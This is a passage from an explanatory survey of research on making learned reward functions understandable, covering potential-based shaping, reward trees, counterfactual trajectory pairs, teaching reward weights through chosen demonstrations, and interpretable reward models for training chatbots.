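The original robot loses points wherever it goes, while the new one loses them only when it makes a poor choice. Both routes' totals have gone up by 47, to 0 for the hall and −10 for the living room, so the hall route is still better by 10 points. Entering a place adds its potential and leaving it subtracts the same amount, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting place, and the robot can't choose where it starts. The same cancellation happens in any building and, with discounted totals, for any γ below 1.

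Jenner and Gleave use an algorithm to choose the potential. The algorithm needs only the reward network's outputs, so the network can have any internal structure. One version minimizes the average size of the rewards, which tends to leave most of them near zero. Another keeps the reward as steady as possible from one step to the next, so that a reader can follow the trend. In the robot example, the change reduces the total size of the four rewards from 121 to 44.

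The algorithm was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in the corner. The reward was disguised by adding shaping, based either on the distance to the goal or on random numbers, until the picture was hard to make sense of. The algorithm recovered something close to the original each time. It also did well with a reward that favours a diagonal path to the goal.

Rewards learned by an algorithm were harder to clean up. A reward learned from simulated preferences still looked very noisy after shaping, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. A reward learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward, and shaping couldn't remove the difference. In mountain car, a standard control task, the learned rewards became much simpler but kept some noise.

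The leftover noise probably reflects a real difference between the learned reward and the true one, because shaping can remove only the complications that never matter. The researchers checked this in mountain car by disguising the true reward, and the algorithm simplified the disguised versions without leaving the same noise. An engineer who still sees noise after running the algorithm has a reason to collect more feedback before training a robot.

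Two equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but one can be much easier to learn from. Training may stop short of that policy, so the agent could behave differently from what the simplified reward suggests. Jenner and Gleave think only trained practitioners should have to worry about this, but an owner reading the simplified version would have no way of knowing about it.

A simpler reward may be a worse explanation for owners. A potential of −57 for the kitchen and −40 for the hall gives another version of the robot's reward, in which the sizes of the rewards add up to 44. Here the living room has no penalty, and the robot earns 10 points for entering the study from the hall. This version looks like a prize for avoiding the living room, while the other looks like a fine for using it. Neither version shows that the living room is treated differently because of the person on the sofa.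 Jenner and Gleave judged readability from plots of the rewards, so their results don't show how a lay reader would interpret either version.

### Learning the reward as a flow chart

Another option is to avoid the unreadable network altogether. A *reward tree* is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about features, such as "Is the robot within a metre of a person?" Each path through the chart ends at a *leaf*, which gives the reward for every moment that fits the answers along the way. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, fit such a tree to people's choices between trajectories in four steps:

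1. Give each trajectory a score, so that the ones people preferred more often score higher.
2. Spread that score evenly over the moments in the trajectory.
3. Keep adding the question that best separates high-scoring moments from low-scoring ones. The reward at each leaf is the average over the moments that end up there.
4. Remove questions again, and keep the tree that best balances predicting people's choices against having few leaves.

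Suppose customers' choices give three 20-second deliveries scores of 0, −20 and −40, or 0, −1 and −2 per second. The robot was within a metre of a person for 0, 5 and 15 seconds of those deliveries, respectively. The leaf for "within a metre" then gets (5 × −1 + 15 × −2) / 20 = −1.75, and the leaf for all other moments gets (20 × 0 + 15 × −1 + 5 × −2) / 40 = −0.625. The tree scores closeness as worse, but it also penalises seconds when the robot was not close to anyone, because people judged whole deliveries and their choices don't show which seconds they minded.

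That weakness caused trouble in one of Bewley and Lecue's own tests. They collected preferences from 62 people through a survey covering four simulated tasks and trained agents on the resulting trees. In a lunar landing game and a pole-balancing task, the agents did nearly as well as they had with preferences generated from the true reward. In a driving task called RoboCar, the car sometimes drove to the goal and sometimes made no attempt to reach it. The tree showed why:

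| Position of the car | Effect on reward | Sensible? |
|---|---|---|
| Very close to the goal | Largest reward | Yes |
| Fairly close to the goal | Smaller reward | Yes |
| Further away, outside a narrow corridor around its starting line | Penalty | No |
| Further away, inside the corridor, facing away from the goal | Reward | No |

The car always started facing right. In most of the recorded drives that reached the goal, the goal happened to be ahead of the car, so it went straight and stayed in the corridor. The algorithm therefore wrongly treated staying in the corridor as part of what people liked. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. The imaginary car that learned to reward a dashboard light is another example.

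Bewley and Lecue also used the tree to write short report cards for individual drives. Two late drives ranked in the top tenth by learned reward, so both would have looked like successes from their total rewards alone. According to the report cards, one earned its reward by approaching the goal and the other by driving straight ahead while the goal was behind it.

In another test, one person gave feedback while an agent learned the lunar landing game. The first tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. The researchers then spread the same amount of feedback over more of the training, which gave the person time to react to the agent's behaviour. The new tree penalised descending too fast, and the landings became softer. A reader could see the difference between the two objectives in the trees without watching any landings, although in these tests the researchers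 read the trees and the participants supplied preferences.

Making a reward function readable reduces its accuracy. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) compared trees with neural networks on three simulated aircraft tasks in *Reward Learning with Trees*: flying in formation with another jet, chasing it, and landing. Each method learned from 1,000 preferences that a program generated from the true reward. They then measured how much performance an agent lost by using the learned reward, on a scale where 0 means it did as well as with the true reward and 1 means it did no better than a random policy.

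| Task | Original way of choosing questions | Improved way |
|---|---|---|
| Formation flying | 0.284 | 0.120 |
| Chasing | 0.126 | 0.040 |
| Landing | 0.062 | 0.050 |

The improved method adds whichever question most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences. Neural networks still did better on all three tasks, with a loss of 0.000 in formation flying and 0.014 in landing. The gap was largest in formation flying, which has the simplest true reward, a plain weighted sum. A tree gives every moment in a leaf the same reward, so it can only approximate a gradual change in reward with a series of steps. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the gap shrinks as the true reward becomes more irregular, but three tasks aren't enough to establish it. Performance held up until about 20% of the preferences were wrong, which is encouraging for using the method with human feedback.

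The trees had around 20 leaves. The researchers looked closely at one with 17, from the chasing task. It had correctly learned a severe penalty for flying below an altitude of 50. However, the true reward was highest at a distance of 20 from the other jet, and the smallest distance threshold in the tree was 43.3. The tree also used features that don't appear in the true reward, so someone who read it as the designer's objective would have been wrong about both the best distance and which features mattered.

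An engineer can trace each leaf of the tree back to the preferences behind it. The low-altitude leaf contained 30 moments from four flights. In 49 comparisons, one flight had entered that leaf and the other had entered the neighbouring leaf at a safe altitude, and the safe flight won every time. If real people had made the comparisons, a good answer to a pilot's question would be "It avoids flying low because people rejected low flights in all 49 comparisons."

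The tree can also be used to describe a single flight in words. In one example, the reward rises over the first 16 steps as the aircraft closes in on the other jet, then drops sharply when the aircraft goes below the altitude limit. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a pilot might value such a description, but they left work with human preferences to future research.

In 2022, Kalra and Brown proposed *differentiable* decision trees, in which gradual numerical training can adjust all the questions at once instead of one at a time. With either method, the questions are readable only if the inputs are, so somebody has to choose and measure the features first. "Is the altitude below 50?" makes sense to a pilot, but a tree that used the brightness of one pixel in the delivery robot's camera would be no easier to read than a network.

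### Showing the same moment with two outcomes

A person can also learn about a reward function from examples, without seeing its structure. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) take a short piece of an agent's behaviour and create an alternative that starts from the same state. The person sees both, with the average reward per step for each. In their example, a car that drives straight gets 4 and a car that swerves towards the other lane gets 2, so the person might guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

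For the delivery robot, five quiet seconds in the hall might average −1 per second and five seconds past the sofa −5. An owner would probably guess that the person on the sofa made the difference, but one pair can't rule out the rug. The choice of pairs therefore matters, and Wehner and colleagues score each candidate on six criteria:

- *Validity*: the two pieces should receive clearly different rewards.
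- *Proximity*: they should otherwise be similar, so that there are few possible reasons for the difference.
- *Diversity*: a new pair should differ from earlier ones in its length, its starting time, and whether the alternative is better or worse.
- *State importance*: the pair should start at a moment when the agent strongly prefers some actions to others.
- *Realisticness*: the alternative should be something an agent trained on this reward might do, which the method judges by how well it scores compared with the original.
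- *Sparsity*: both pieces should be short.

The program puts the six measurements on a common scale, weights them, and adds them up. The criteria conflict, so no pair does best on all of them. For instance, larger differences in reward tend to come from longer and less similar pieces. The paper's printed formula for state importance is the ordinary entropy of the policy, which is largest when the agent has no preference between actions, the opposite of what the text describes. If the program used the formula as printed, the results for that criterion would be hard to interpret.

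To find a good pair, the researchers adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs. The search tries every moment of the original run as a starting point and builds an alternative one action at a time. Before settling on each action, it repeats the following steps ten times:

1. Pick a promising sequence of actions that still has untried continuations.
2. Add one new action to it.
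3. Complete the alternative with random actions, with a 35% chance of stopping at each step.
4. Score the finished pair on the six criteria, and use the result to update the estimates for the actions that led to it.

The search then takes the action with the best estimate and continues. To save time, it skips actions that the agent would almost never choose. Wehner and colleagues compared this search with random alternatives and with a simpler method that departs from the original for three steps and then follows the agent's policy.

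| | Monte Carlo search | Depart, then follow the policy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality on the six criteria | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds to produce one pair | 14.9 | 5.5 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

The test used a simulated burning building in which an agent rescues seven people and can use a fire extinguisher. The true reward was 10 points for each rescue and 1 for each step with the extinguisher. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned a version of this reward from 1,000 demonstrations. A neural network stood in for the person receiving explanations. It was trained on 800 pairs, then tested on predicting the learned reward for new behaviour and the difference in reward between the two halves of a new pair.

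The network's predictions correlated with the learned reward at 0.60 or less. It learned most from pairs produced by the Monte Carlo search and much less from random pairs. Giving more weight to validity, meaning large differences in reward, helped most, while favouring short pairs made little difference. With a simple linear model in place of the network, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and the simpler method of producing pairs worked better than the Monte Carlo search. The best way to choose examples may therefore depend on the learner.

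The results are hard to apply to people. At a minute per pair, 800 pairs would take a person more than 13 hours. The network also received 46 hand-made features for each piece of behaviour, such as the number of people saved and the distance to the extinguisher, whereas a person would have to notice what mattered. Wehner and colleagues say that short pairs could be much more valuable to people, who can compare only a few things at once. The experiment shows that the pairs contain usable information about one learned reward in one small environment, but not whether a person could extract that information from a dozen pairs or use it to notice that the reward is wrong.

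The side-by-side driving videos that Amitai and colleagues tested worked much better with named reward bars. Names might also help people compare trajectories scored by a learned network, which provides only the scores. A reward tree could supply the names, because it can describe in words which rules each trajectory triggered. The owner would then see that the robot scored −5 per second beside the sofa because of the rule "within a metre of a person".

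## Choosing demonstrations that teach the objective

An owner watching a robot at home can see what it does but not how its actions are scored. The manufacturer can help the owner infer the reward function by choosing which of the robot's deliveries to show, because some reveal much more about it than others. Choosing them well is a *machine teaching* problem, in which a teacher who already knows a rule looks for the examples that will best help a particular learner work it out. Machine learning is the reverse problem of finding the rule behind given examples.

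Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) show in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* that a learner can need far fewer examples when a teacher chooses them. Suppose a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, and each example is a number labeled as above or below it. To get within 0.001 of the threshold, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it can choose which numbers to ask about. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to give only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

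This works only if the teacher knows how the learner learns. In another of their examples, the learner has to find the slope of a line but always shrinks its estimate towards zero. It would learn the wrong slope from a point exactly on the line, so the teacher has to move the point off the line to compensate. Nobody has such an exact description of how a person learns. Researchers usually assume that people infer the reward from behaviour, much as inverse reinforcement learning does.

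### Why ordinary behaviour teaches so little

People learn little about a robot's reward function from watching its routine behaviour, because infinitely many reward functions fit any optimal behaviour. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, give the example of a self-driving car on an empty highway. It keeps to its lane at the speed limit however it weighs efficiency against distance from other cars. A passenger could ride in it for hours without learning whether it drives aggressively or cautiously, but would learn much more from seeing it merge once in front of another car.

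Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a grid of six squares, one of them grey. The agent loses more for entering the grey square than for entering a white one. One of its routes shows only that grey is no better than white. Another route, from the top right corner, goes around the grey square, and this one demonstration narrows down the reward function as much as seeing the agent's choice in every square.

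### From a demonstration to a constraint

A demonstration is informative because of the paths the robot could have taken but didn't. Let f(chosen) be the feature totals on the robot's path and f(alternative) the totals on some other path to the same place. If the robot makes its total reward as large as possible, the chosen path must score at least as well as the alternative:

w · f(chosen) ≥ w · f(alternative)

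The dot stands for the usual weighted sum. Moving everything to one side gives the constraint:

w · [f(chosen) − f(alternative)] ≥ 0

Each alternative adds a constraint of this kind. The weights that satisfy all the constraints form the *behaviour equivalence class*, the set of reward functions under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best available.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a delivery robot that works outdoors and can go through mud or around it. In a simplified version, each step costs 1 point, so its weight is −1, and each muddy square adds w. The viewer knows about the steps but has to work out w from two demonstrations:

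| | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path the robot takes | 4 steps, no mud | 4 steps, 1 muddy square |
| Alternative | 2 steps, 1 muddy square | 8 steps, no mud |
| Difference in steps | +2 | −4 |
| Difference in mud | −1 | +1 |
| Constraint | −1 × 2 + w × (−1) ≥ 0 | −1 × (−4) + w × 1 ≥ 0 |
| Result | w ≤ −2 | w ≥ −4 |

The first demonstration shows that the robot's penalty for mud is at least as large as its penalty for two extra steps, but a robot that never enters mud would behave the same way. The second shows that the robot will go through mud to save four steps. Together they narrow w to the range from −4 to −2. Repeating either one would not change this range, but it might help a person.

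An owner who knows the indoor delivery robot's other four weights can infer from the hall route only that the closeness weight is −2 or lower. To show a lower limit as well, the manufacturer needs a house where the robot does go past the sofa. Suppose it spends five seconds near the sofa because going round would lose 30 more points on the other features. The owner can then infer that the weight is between −6 and −2, a range that includes the true value of −4.

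Weights that fit the same demonstrations can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. For example, if a layout has two muddy squares on the direct path and a detour of six extra steps, someone who thinks w is −2.5 would expect the robot to go through the mud, losing 5 points instead of 6. Someone who thinks w is −3.5 would expect the detour. The teacher therefore has to consider all the layouts the robot is likely to meet, not just the one on the screen.

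Fixing the step weight at −1 excludes two unhelpful answers, a reward of zero everywhere and the same weights multiplied by some number. Lee and colleagues measure the area covered by the weights that remain possible after a demonstration. The smaller that area, the more informative the demonstration should be.

### Covering the constraints with a few demonstrations

Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes proposed the first selection method of this kind in 2012. It repeatedly adds the demonstration that most reduces the volume of reward weights consistent with the demonstrations so far. It estimates this volume by testing random points. The estimate becomes unreliable when there are many features. It can also fall to zero if the robot demonstrates two equally good actions from the same place, even though many weights still fit.

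Brown and Niekum replaced the volume estimate with a list of constraints to cover:

1. Find the robot's best policy, and calculate the feature totals that would follow from each action it could take.
2. Write down the constraints that the whole policy implies.
3. Delete the redundant ones. If w ≤ −2 is on the list, w ≤ −1 adds nothing.
4. Generate a demonstration from each possible starting point, and note which of the remaining constraints it establishes.
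5. Pick the demonstration that establishes the most constraints, then the one that adds the most new ones, and so on until the list is covered.

They compared the two methods on 20 random grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single move, and the learner was an algorithm.

| | Volume method, 10 million random points | Constraint method |
|---|---|---|
| Moves shown, on average | 8.5 | 17.2 |
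| Squares where the learner then chose a wrong action | 18.6% | 0.7% |
| Time to choose the demonstrations | 2 hours 52 minutes | 1 second |

The volume method looks economical, but it stopped before it had taught the reward.

A learner can infer more if it knows that a teacher picked the examples. Brown and Niekum built an algorithm that checks whether a demonstration would be optimal under a candidate reward and whether a good teacher of that reward would have chosen it. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it needed fewer demonstrations than a standard method. A manufacturer might get a similar benefit by telling owners that it chose demonstration clips to show where a robot's priorities change, though the experiment had no human participants.

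### A car that teaches its driving style

Huang and colleagues tested selected demonstrations on people. Their simulated car trades off distance to another car, acceleration, changes of speed, turning and progress towards its goal. The demonstrations come from 21,216 highway situations, each with one other car.

A learner who reasons exactly needs only one of these demonstrations. In the situation the method picked, every other candidate set of reward weights would have produced at least a slightly different path, so the learner can rule them all out. But a person is unlikely to notice that the car would have turned a few centimetres earlier with different weights.

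The researchers therefore tried models of a less exact viewer, who can't rule out a set of weights if the best path under those weights is close enough to the one shown. Some models discard unlikely weights, while others only lower their probability. Each model measures closeness by reward, by physical distance between the paths, or by strategy, such as merging ahead of the other car or behind it. The program chooses up to ten clips, each time adding the one that would most increase the simulated viewer's belief in the true weights.

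The first study had 191 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, of whom 161 passed an attention check. Each person watched the clips chosen for one of the models. Then, in six new situations, they picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score for each situation was their confidence rating, made negative if they chose the wrong path.

The best model discarded weights and measured the physical distance between paths. People taught with it scored significantly higher than people taught on the assumption of exact reasoning (p = .025). With roughly 27 people per group, that p-value corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. Picking the best of five after seeing the results may also exaggerate the best model's advantage.

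More disappointingly, people taught using the best model didn't clearly outperform another 28 people who received no teaching and watched eight clips from random situations (p = .23).

People who had seen the car merge ahead of another car, but never behind one, did worse on situations that called for merging behind than people who had seen no merging at all. The first group seemed to conclude that the car always merged ahead. Showing more clips did not help in itself (the correlation between the number of clips and performance was 0.03), but showing both strategies did.

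The researchers then added clips until every strategy appeared at least once, and tested this on 53 more people. The best model with these additions outperformed the random clips by about half a standard deviation (p = .049). Random clips that covered every strategy did not do significantly better than the original random clips (p = .159). Correcting for the number of comparisons would probably make the first result non-significant, so this is modest evidence for modelling the viewer. The advice to show both sides of a trade-off has better support. The mud example supports it for a different reason, since a viewer who sees only the detour can't put an upper limit on the penalty for mud.

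### Easy demonstrations first

Lee and colleagues borrowed from classroom teaching. The most informative demonstrations are often close calls, in which a slightly different reward weight would change the robot's path, but a person has to count steps carefully to learn anything from them. So it seemed reasonable to start with clear cases and build up to the close calls.

They ran two online studies with 162 people. Participants learned three grid games, including the mud delivery and one in which an agent is penalised less for moving once it has picked up a skateboard. Plain shapes and colours replaced the mud and the skateboard so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. After watching the clips for each game, participants drew the agent's best route in six new layouts, two easy, two medium and two hard. The researchers called a layout easy if many different weights would lead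 to the right route. This rating predicted performance well. Participants drew 89% of easy routes correctly, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones.

The first study, with 54 people, compared clips that were highly, moderately or barely informative, as measured by the area of reward weights still consistent with each clip. The highly informative clips led to 61% correct routes, compared with 65% for the moderate clips and 67% for the least informative. These differences weren't significant, but if people reasoned like the algorithm, the highly informative clips should have led to much better results. People also tended to rate the highly informative clips as less informative.

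The other 108 people saw five clips per game, which ran from easy to hard, ran from hard to easy, or were all hard. The order made no difference overall. On the hard layouts, people who had seen only hard clips got 46% right, while those who had started with easy ones got 34% (p = .05). The simplest explanation is that people did best on tests that resembled the clips they had watched.

The pictures themselves mattered more. In half the groups, each clip left out irrelevant mud and changed as little as possible from the one before, which made it easier to see why the robot had changed its route. People in these groups got 45% of the hard layouts right, compared with 31% for people who saw cluttered scenes that changed a lot (p < .001). The clip design made no difference on the easier layouts, and every group got fewer than half of the hard layouts right.

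Participants' comments showed that they weren't all inferring a reward. One described weighing up what was worthwhile, and another described memorising the patterns in each level. Two coders sorted the same 47 comments, classing 25 and 27 as reward inference and 7 and 9 as copying. The rest were unclear. A viewer who copies will do well in familiar layouts and badly in new ones, and constraining the reward weights more precisely won't help them.

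### Starting from what the viewer expects

A program can also overestimate how much a demonstration teaches because it compares the demonstration with paths no person would consider. Standard methods generate these paths by changing one of the robot's actions and then letting the robot follow its usual policy. In the mud game, the resulting path can avoid the mud and then go through it a moment later. A person is more likely to compare the robot's path with the whole route they expected.

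In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) choose demonstrations with a program that samples sets of weights the viewer might currently believe. For each possible demonstration, the program works out which route each of these beliefs would lead the viewer to expect. It picks the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of beliefs, updates its estimate of what the viewer believes, and repeats. After the first mud demonstration, for example, the viewer knows that mud is bad and may expect a long detour next time. A clip of the robot driving straight through the mud is then useful because it contradicts that expectation.

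The study had 216 online participants, 212 of whom the researchers included in the analysis. It compared this method with the earlier one and separately tested whether to introduce the features gradually, such as mud against steps, then battery charging against steps, then all three. These are the shares of correct routes:

| Clips chosen by | Features introduced gradually | Easy layouts | Hard layouts | All layouts |
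|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Earlier method | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Viewer's expectations | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Viewer's expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

With the rows for each method combined, choosing surprising clips raised the score on hard layouts from 37% to 44% (p = .048) but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83% (p = .002). It had no significant effect overall. The table suggests that surprising clips were harmful only when people had to learn about all the features at once. The combination in the last row scored highest overall, but by only 1 percentage point, and people who received it reported the most mental effort.

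### Checking what the viewer has learned

All of these methods fix the clips in advance, so they can't adjust when a viewer misunderstands one. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) adds questions during the teaching. The program represents the viewer's possible beliefs as a cloud of points, each standing for one set of weights. After a demonstration, points that conflict with it count for less. A wrong answer moves the cloud towards weights that would explain the mistake.

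Each lesson covers one small part of the reward, such as the limits on the penalty for mud, and ends with a test. Someone who gets the test wrong sees the correct route, a simpler demonstration of the point they missed, and another test. If they fail again, they get further tests with corrections until they answer correctly.

The researchers analysed data from 204 of the 206 people they recruited, in three equal groups. One group watched only the clips, another also took the tests and saw corrections, and the third got all of that plus the extra demonstrations and tests. The median number of clips and tests was the same in every group. The table shows *regret*, which is how much less reward a participant's route earns than the best route, so lower is better.

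| | Regret |
|---|---|
| Clips only | 0.42 |
| Clips, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Clips, tests, corrections and extra help | 0.24 |

Full teaching reduced regret by 43% compared with clips alone (p = .027). Most of the reduction came from the harder skateboard game, where regret was 0.33 with full teaching and 0.62 with clips alone. This is the clearest success in this line of work, but it doesn't show that adapting to the individual was responsible, because the middle group had most of the improvement and did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

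Despite this difference, participants in all three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the game. A test that reveals a mistake without explaining it can also be frustrating. In the skateboard game, the middle group rated the teaching less usable than people who only watched clips did (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5), and several wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

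In a later student project, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried another classroom technique, showing some participants a wrong route and asking them to explain and correct it. The wrong routes were common mistakes from the earlier research, such as cutting through mud because the penalty seemed smaller than the penalty for two steps. Another group predicted the route and explained their reasoning, and a control group only predicted it.

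Neither addition made a significant difference, either immediately or a day or so later. But only 39 people took part and 30 came back, leaving 8 to 12 in each group, so the study could have missed quite a large effect. The participants' written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and trade-offs, and only 2 mostly referred back to earlier demonstrations. People who reasoned about costs generally predicted the robot better, but Narayan points out that people who naturally think this way may simply be better at the task.

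### Showing failures as well as successes

A person teaching a robot needs to know what the robot has learned so far. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024) studied people who steered a simulated robot across a grid to one of two goals. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward function from their demonstrations, and the robot learned a policy from that function.

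This reward function had a separate weight for every square, so a list of weights would have meant little to anyone. The system simulates the robot from many starting points and counts a run as successful if it ends at a goal the person has demonstrated. It then shows the person five runs with about the same proportion of failures as the full set, rounding the number of failures up. If the robot succeeds from 92% of the squares, the person sees four successes and one failure. This method only requires a way to simulate the policy, so it works without a model of how people infer rewards, or even an algorithm that learns a reward.

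The study had 26 participants. Some saw clips of five runs after each batch of demonstrations, and the others saw none until the end. To test participants' understanding, Gu and colleagues asked which way the robot would move from particular squares and which goal it would reach. They report that the clips improved people's understanding, made their teaching more efficient and improved the robot's performance. The sample was small, and a processing error removed six people's answers about goals. Most participants also rated their experience of robotics and machine learning at 4 or more out of 7, so it is unclear how well this would work for beginners.

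The clips show where the robot goes wrong but not why. If the robot stops short of the goal, the person has to guess whether the reward is wrong for one square or for a whole region.

### Features the viewer doesn't know about

Methods that teach weights also require the viewer to know which features the weights apply to. Huang and colleagues state this assumption and leave agreement on the features to future work. In their 2022 and 2024 studies, Lee and colleagues told participants the features before showing any clips, so participants already knew that mud mattered and had to learn only how much.

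This is a serious limitation, as a small change to the mud example shows. Suppose the robot also avoids a noisy grating, and it takes four steps instead of two to go round it. There is no mud on either path. A viewer who knows only about steps and mud would get this constraint:

−1 × (4 − 2) + w × (0 − 0) ≥ 0

That gives −2 ≥ 0, which no value of w can satisfy. A careful viewer might at least realise something is missing. But if there is mud beside the grating, the constraint becomes w ≤ −2 again. The behaviour then makes sense to the viewer, who draws a false conclusion about mud and doesn't learn anything about noise.

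More clips of the same kind won't fix this. The teaching program models the viewer only as a set of weights on the listed features, so it would treat the misunderstanding as a wrong belief about mud and choose more clips to correct that. Even the 2024 method, which can reset its model of the viewer after heavily conflicting answers, would restart with the same list. Telling owners the features first, then using demonstrations to teach the trade-offs, seems much safer than hoping they will discover the list themselves.

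*Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2021) notes that these methods assume the teacher knows both the true reward and how the learner learns. They choose clips to convey the reward the robot has, even if the owner would want a different one. The indoor robot's reward leaves out spilled tea. An owner could learn this from a clip in which the robot spills the tea to arrive two seconds sooner, but the program compares routes only on the five features it was given, so nothing would lead it to pick that clip.

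## Explaining the reward models used to train language models

The delivery robot's manufacturer chose its clips using a list of five features, but a company that trains a chatbot usually has no such list. Instead, it collects people's choices between pairs of answers and trains a neural network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score higher. Researchers call this procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

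### One number from many choices

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose somebody asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is a page with headings and scores 1.5. Answer B is a single sentence and scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. The training penalty is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chose A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over many choices.

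Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability as scores of 1.5 and 0.5, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. The gap between two scores is also hard to interpret, because its typical size varies between models. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, compares two of them. The average gap between two answers was 4 to 10 points in one model and 0.02 to 0.10 in the other.

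The score also can't show why A won. A is longer and has headings, and it may be more accurate or friendlier. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a name earlier in the alphabet. A standard reward model starts without that common sense and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

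### Separate scores for separate qualities

One remedy is to score qualities such as helpfulness and honesty separately, much like the robot's reward components. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, ArmoRM, which was built from a language model with 8 billion parameters. ArmoRM learned to predict ratings for 19 qualities by training on answers already rated for particular qualities. A second, smaller network uses the user's question to set a weight for each quality, which determines how much that quality counts. Safety can therefore count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

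With invented numbers and only three of the 19 qualities, the rice question might come out like this:

| Quality | Weight for this question | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Safety | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.68** | **0.72** |

The short answer wins because it is more correct, although it is less helpful. The gap is only 0.04, but ArmoRM multiplies it by a scaling factor before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. With a factor of 100, the value at the start of training, the short answer has a 98% chance of winning.

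Most of the 19 scores rose with the length of the answer, so Wang and colleagues subtracted some of the length score from each:

r′ = r − λ · r_length

They chose λ separately for each quality so that the corrected score did not correlate with the length score across a reference dataset. Longer answers could still score higher on some kinds of question, as long as they scored lower on others.

The named scores didn't make ArmoRM less accurate overall. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, while a single-score model of the same size scored 83.6. ArmoRM did slightly worse on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4) but much better on difficult chat (76.8 against 65.1).

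That benchmark tests the model's choices, not its explanations. The score is exactly the weighted sum of its parts, but the "honesty" part is a prediction of the rating an answer would get for honesty, and the name can mislead as easily as "flatness" did for the landing robot. The weights also change with every question, and people can't interpret the network that sets them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a person who saw that a score was 40% helpfulness and 60% length would notice the bias towards length, but this example is hypothetical, and their evaluation had no human readers.

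Later work has mostly put ArmoRM to technical uses. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combines pairs of ArmoRM's scores into training objectives, then tests the trained models on scores left out of training. *reward-lens* traces where in the network the preference for one answer over another forms. In the single-score model, it forms about 90% of the way through the layers, whatever quality is being compared. In ArmoRM, it forms earlier, and the location varies much more from one pair of answers to the next. Knowing the location might help an engineer find a fault, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know what the chatbot's training rewarded.

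### Rubrics that a judge scores item by item

A *rubric* is a marking scheme written in ordinary sentences, so it looks like the most readable kind of reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric for each training question, usually with a good reference answer to work from. Each rubric item belongs to a category with a fixed weight. During training, the chatbot writes 16 answers to a question, and another language model, the *judge*, decides which items each answer satisfies. An answer's reward is the total weight of the items it satisfies divided by the total weight of all items.

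One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose a chatbot does the calculation correctly and then recommends all 780:

| Item, shortened | Category | Weight | Earned |
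|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's own measurements | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the blood result | Optional | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 |
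| **Total** | | **5.3** | **2.0** |

An answer that gives a dose five times too large gets a reward of 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. Even a doctor would need to see the rubric, not just the 0.38, to object that this answer deserves no reward.

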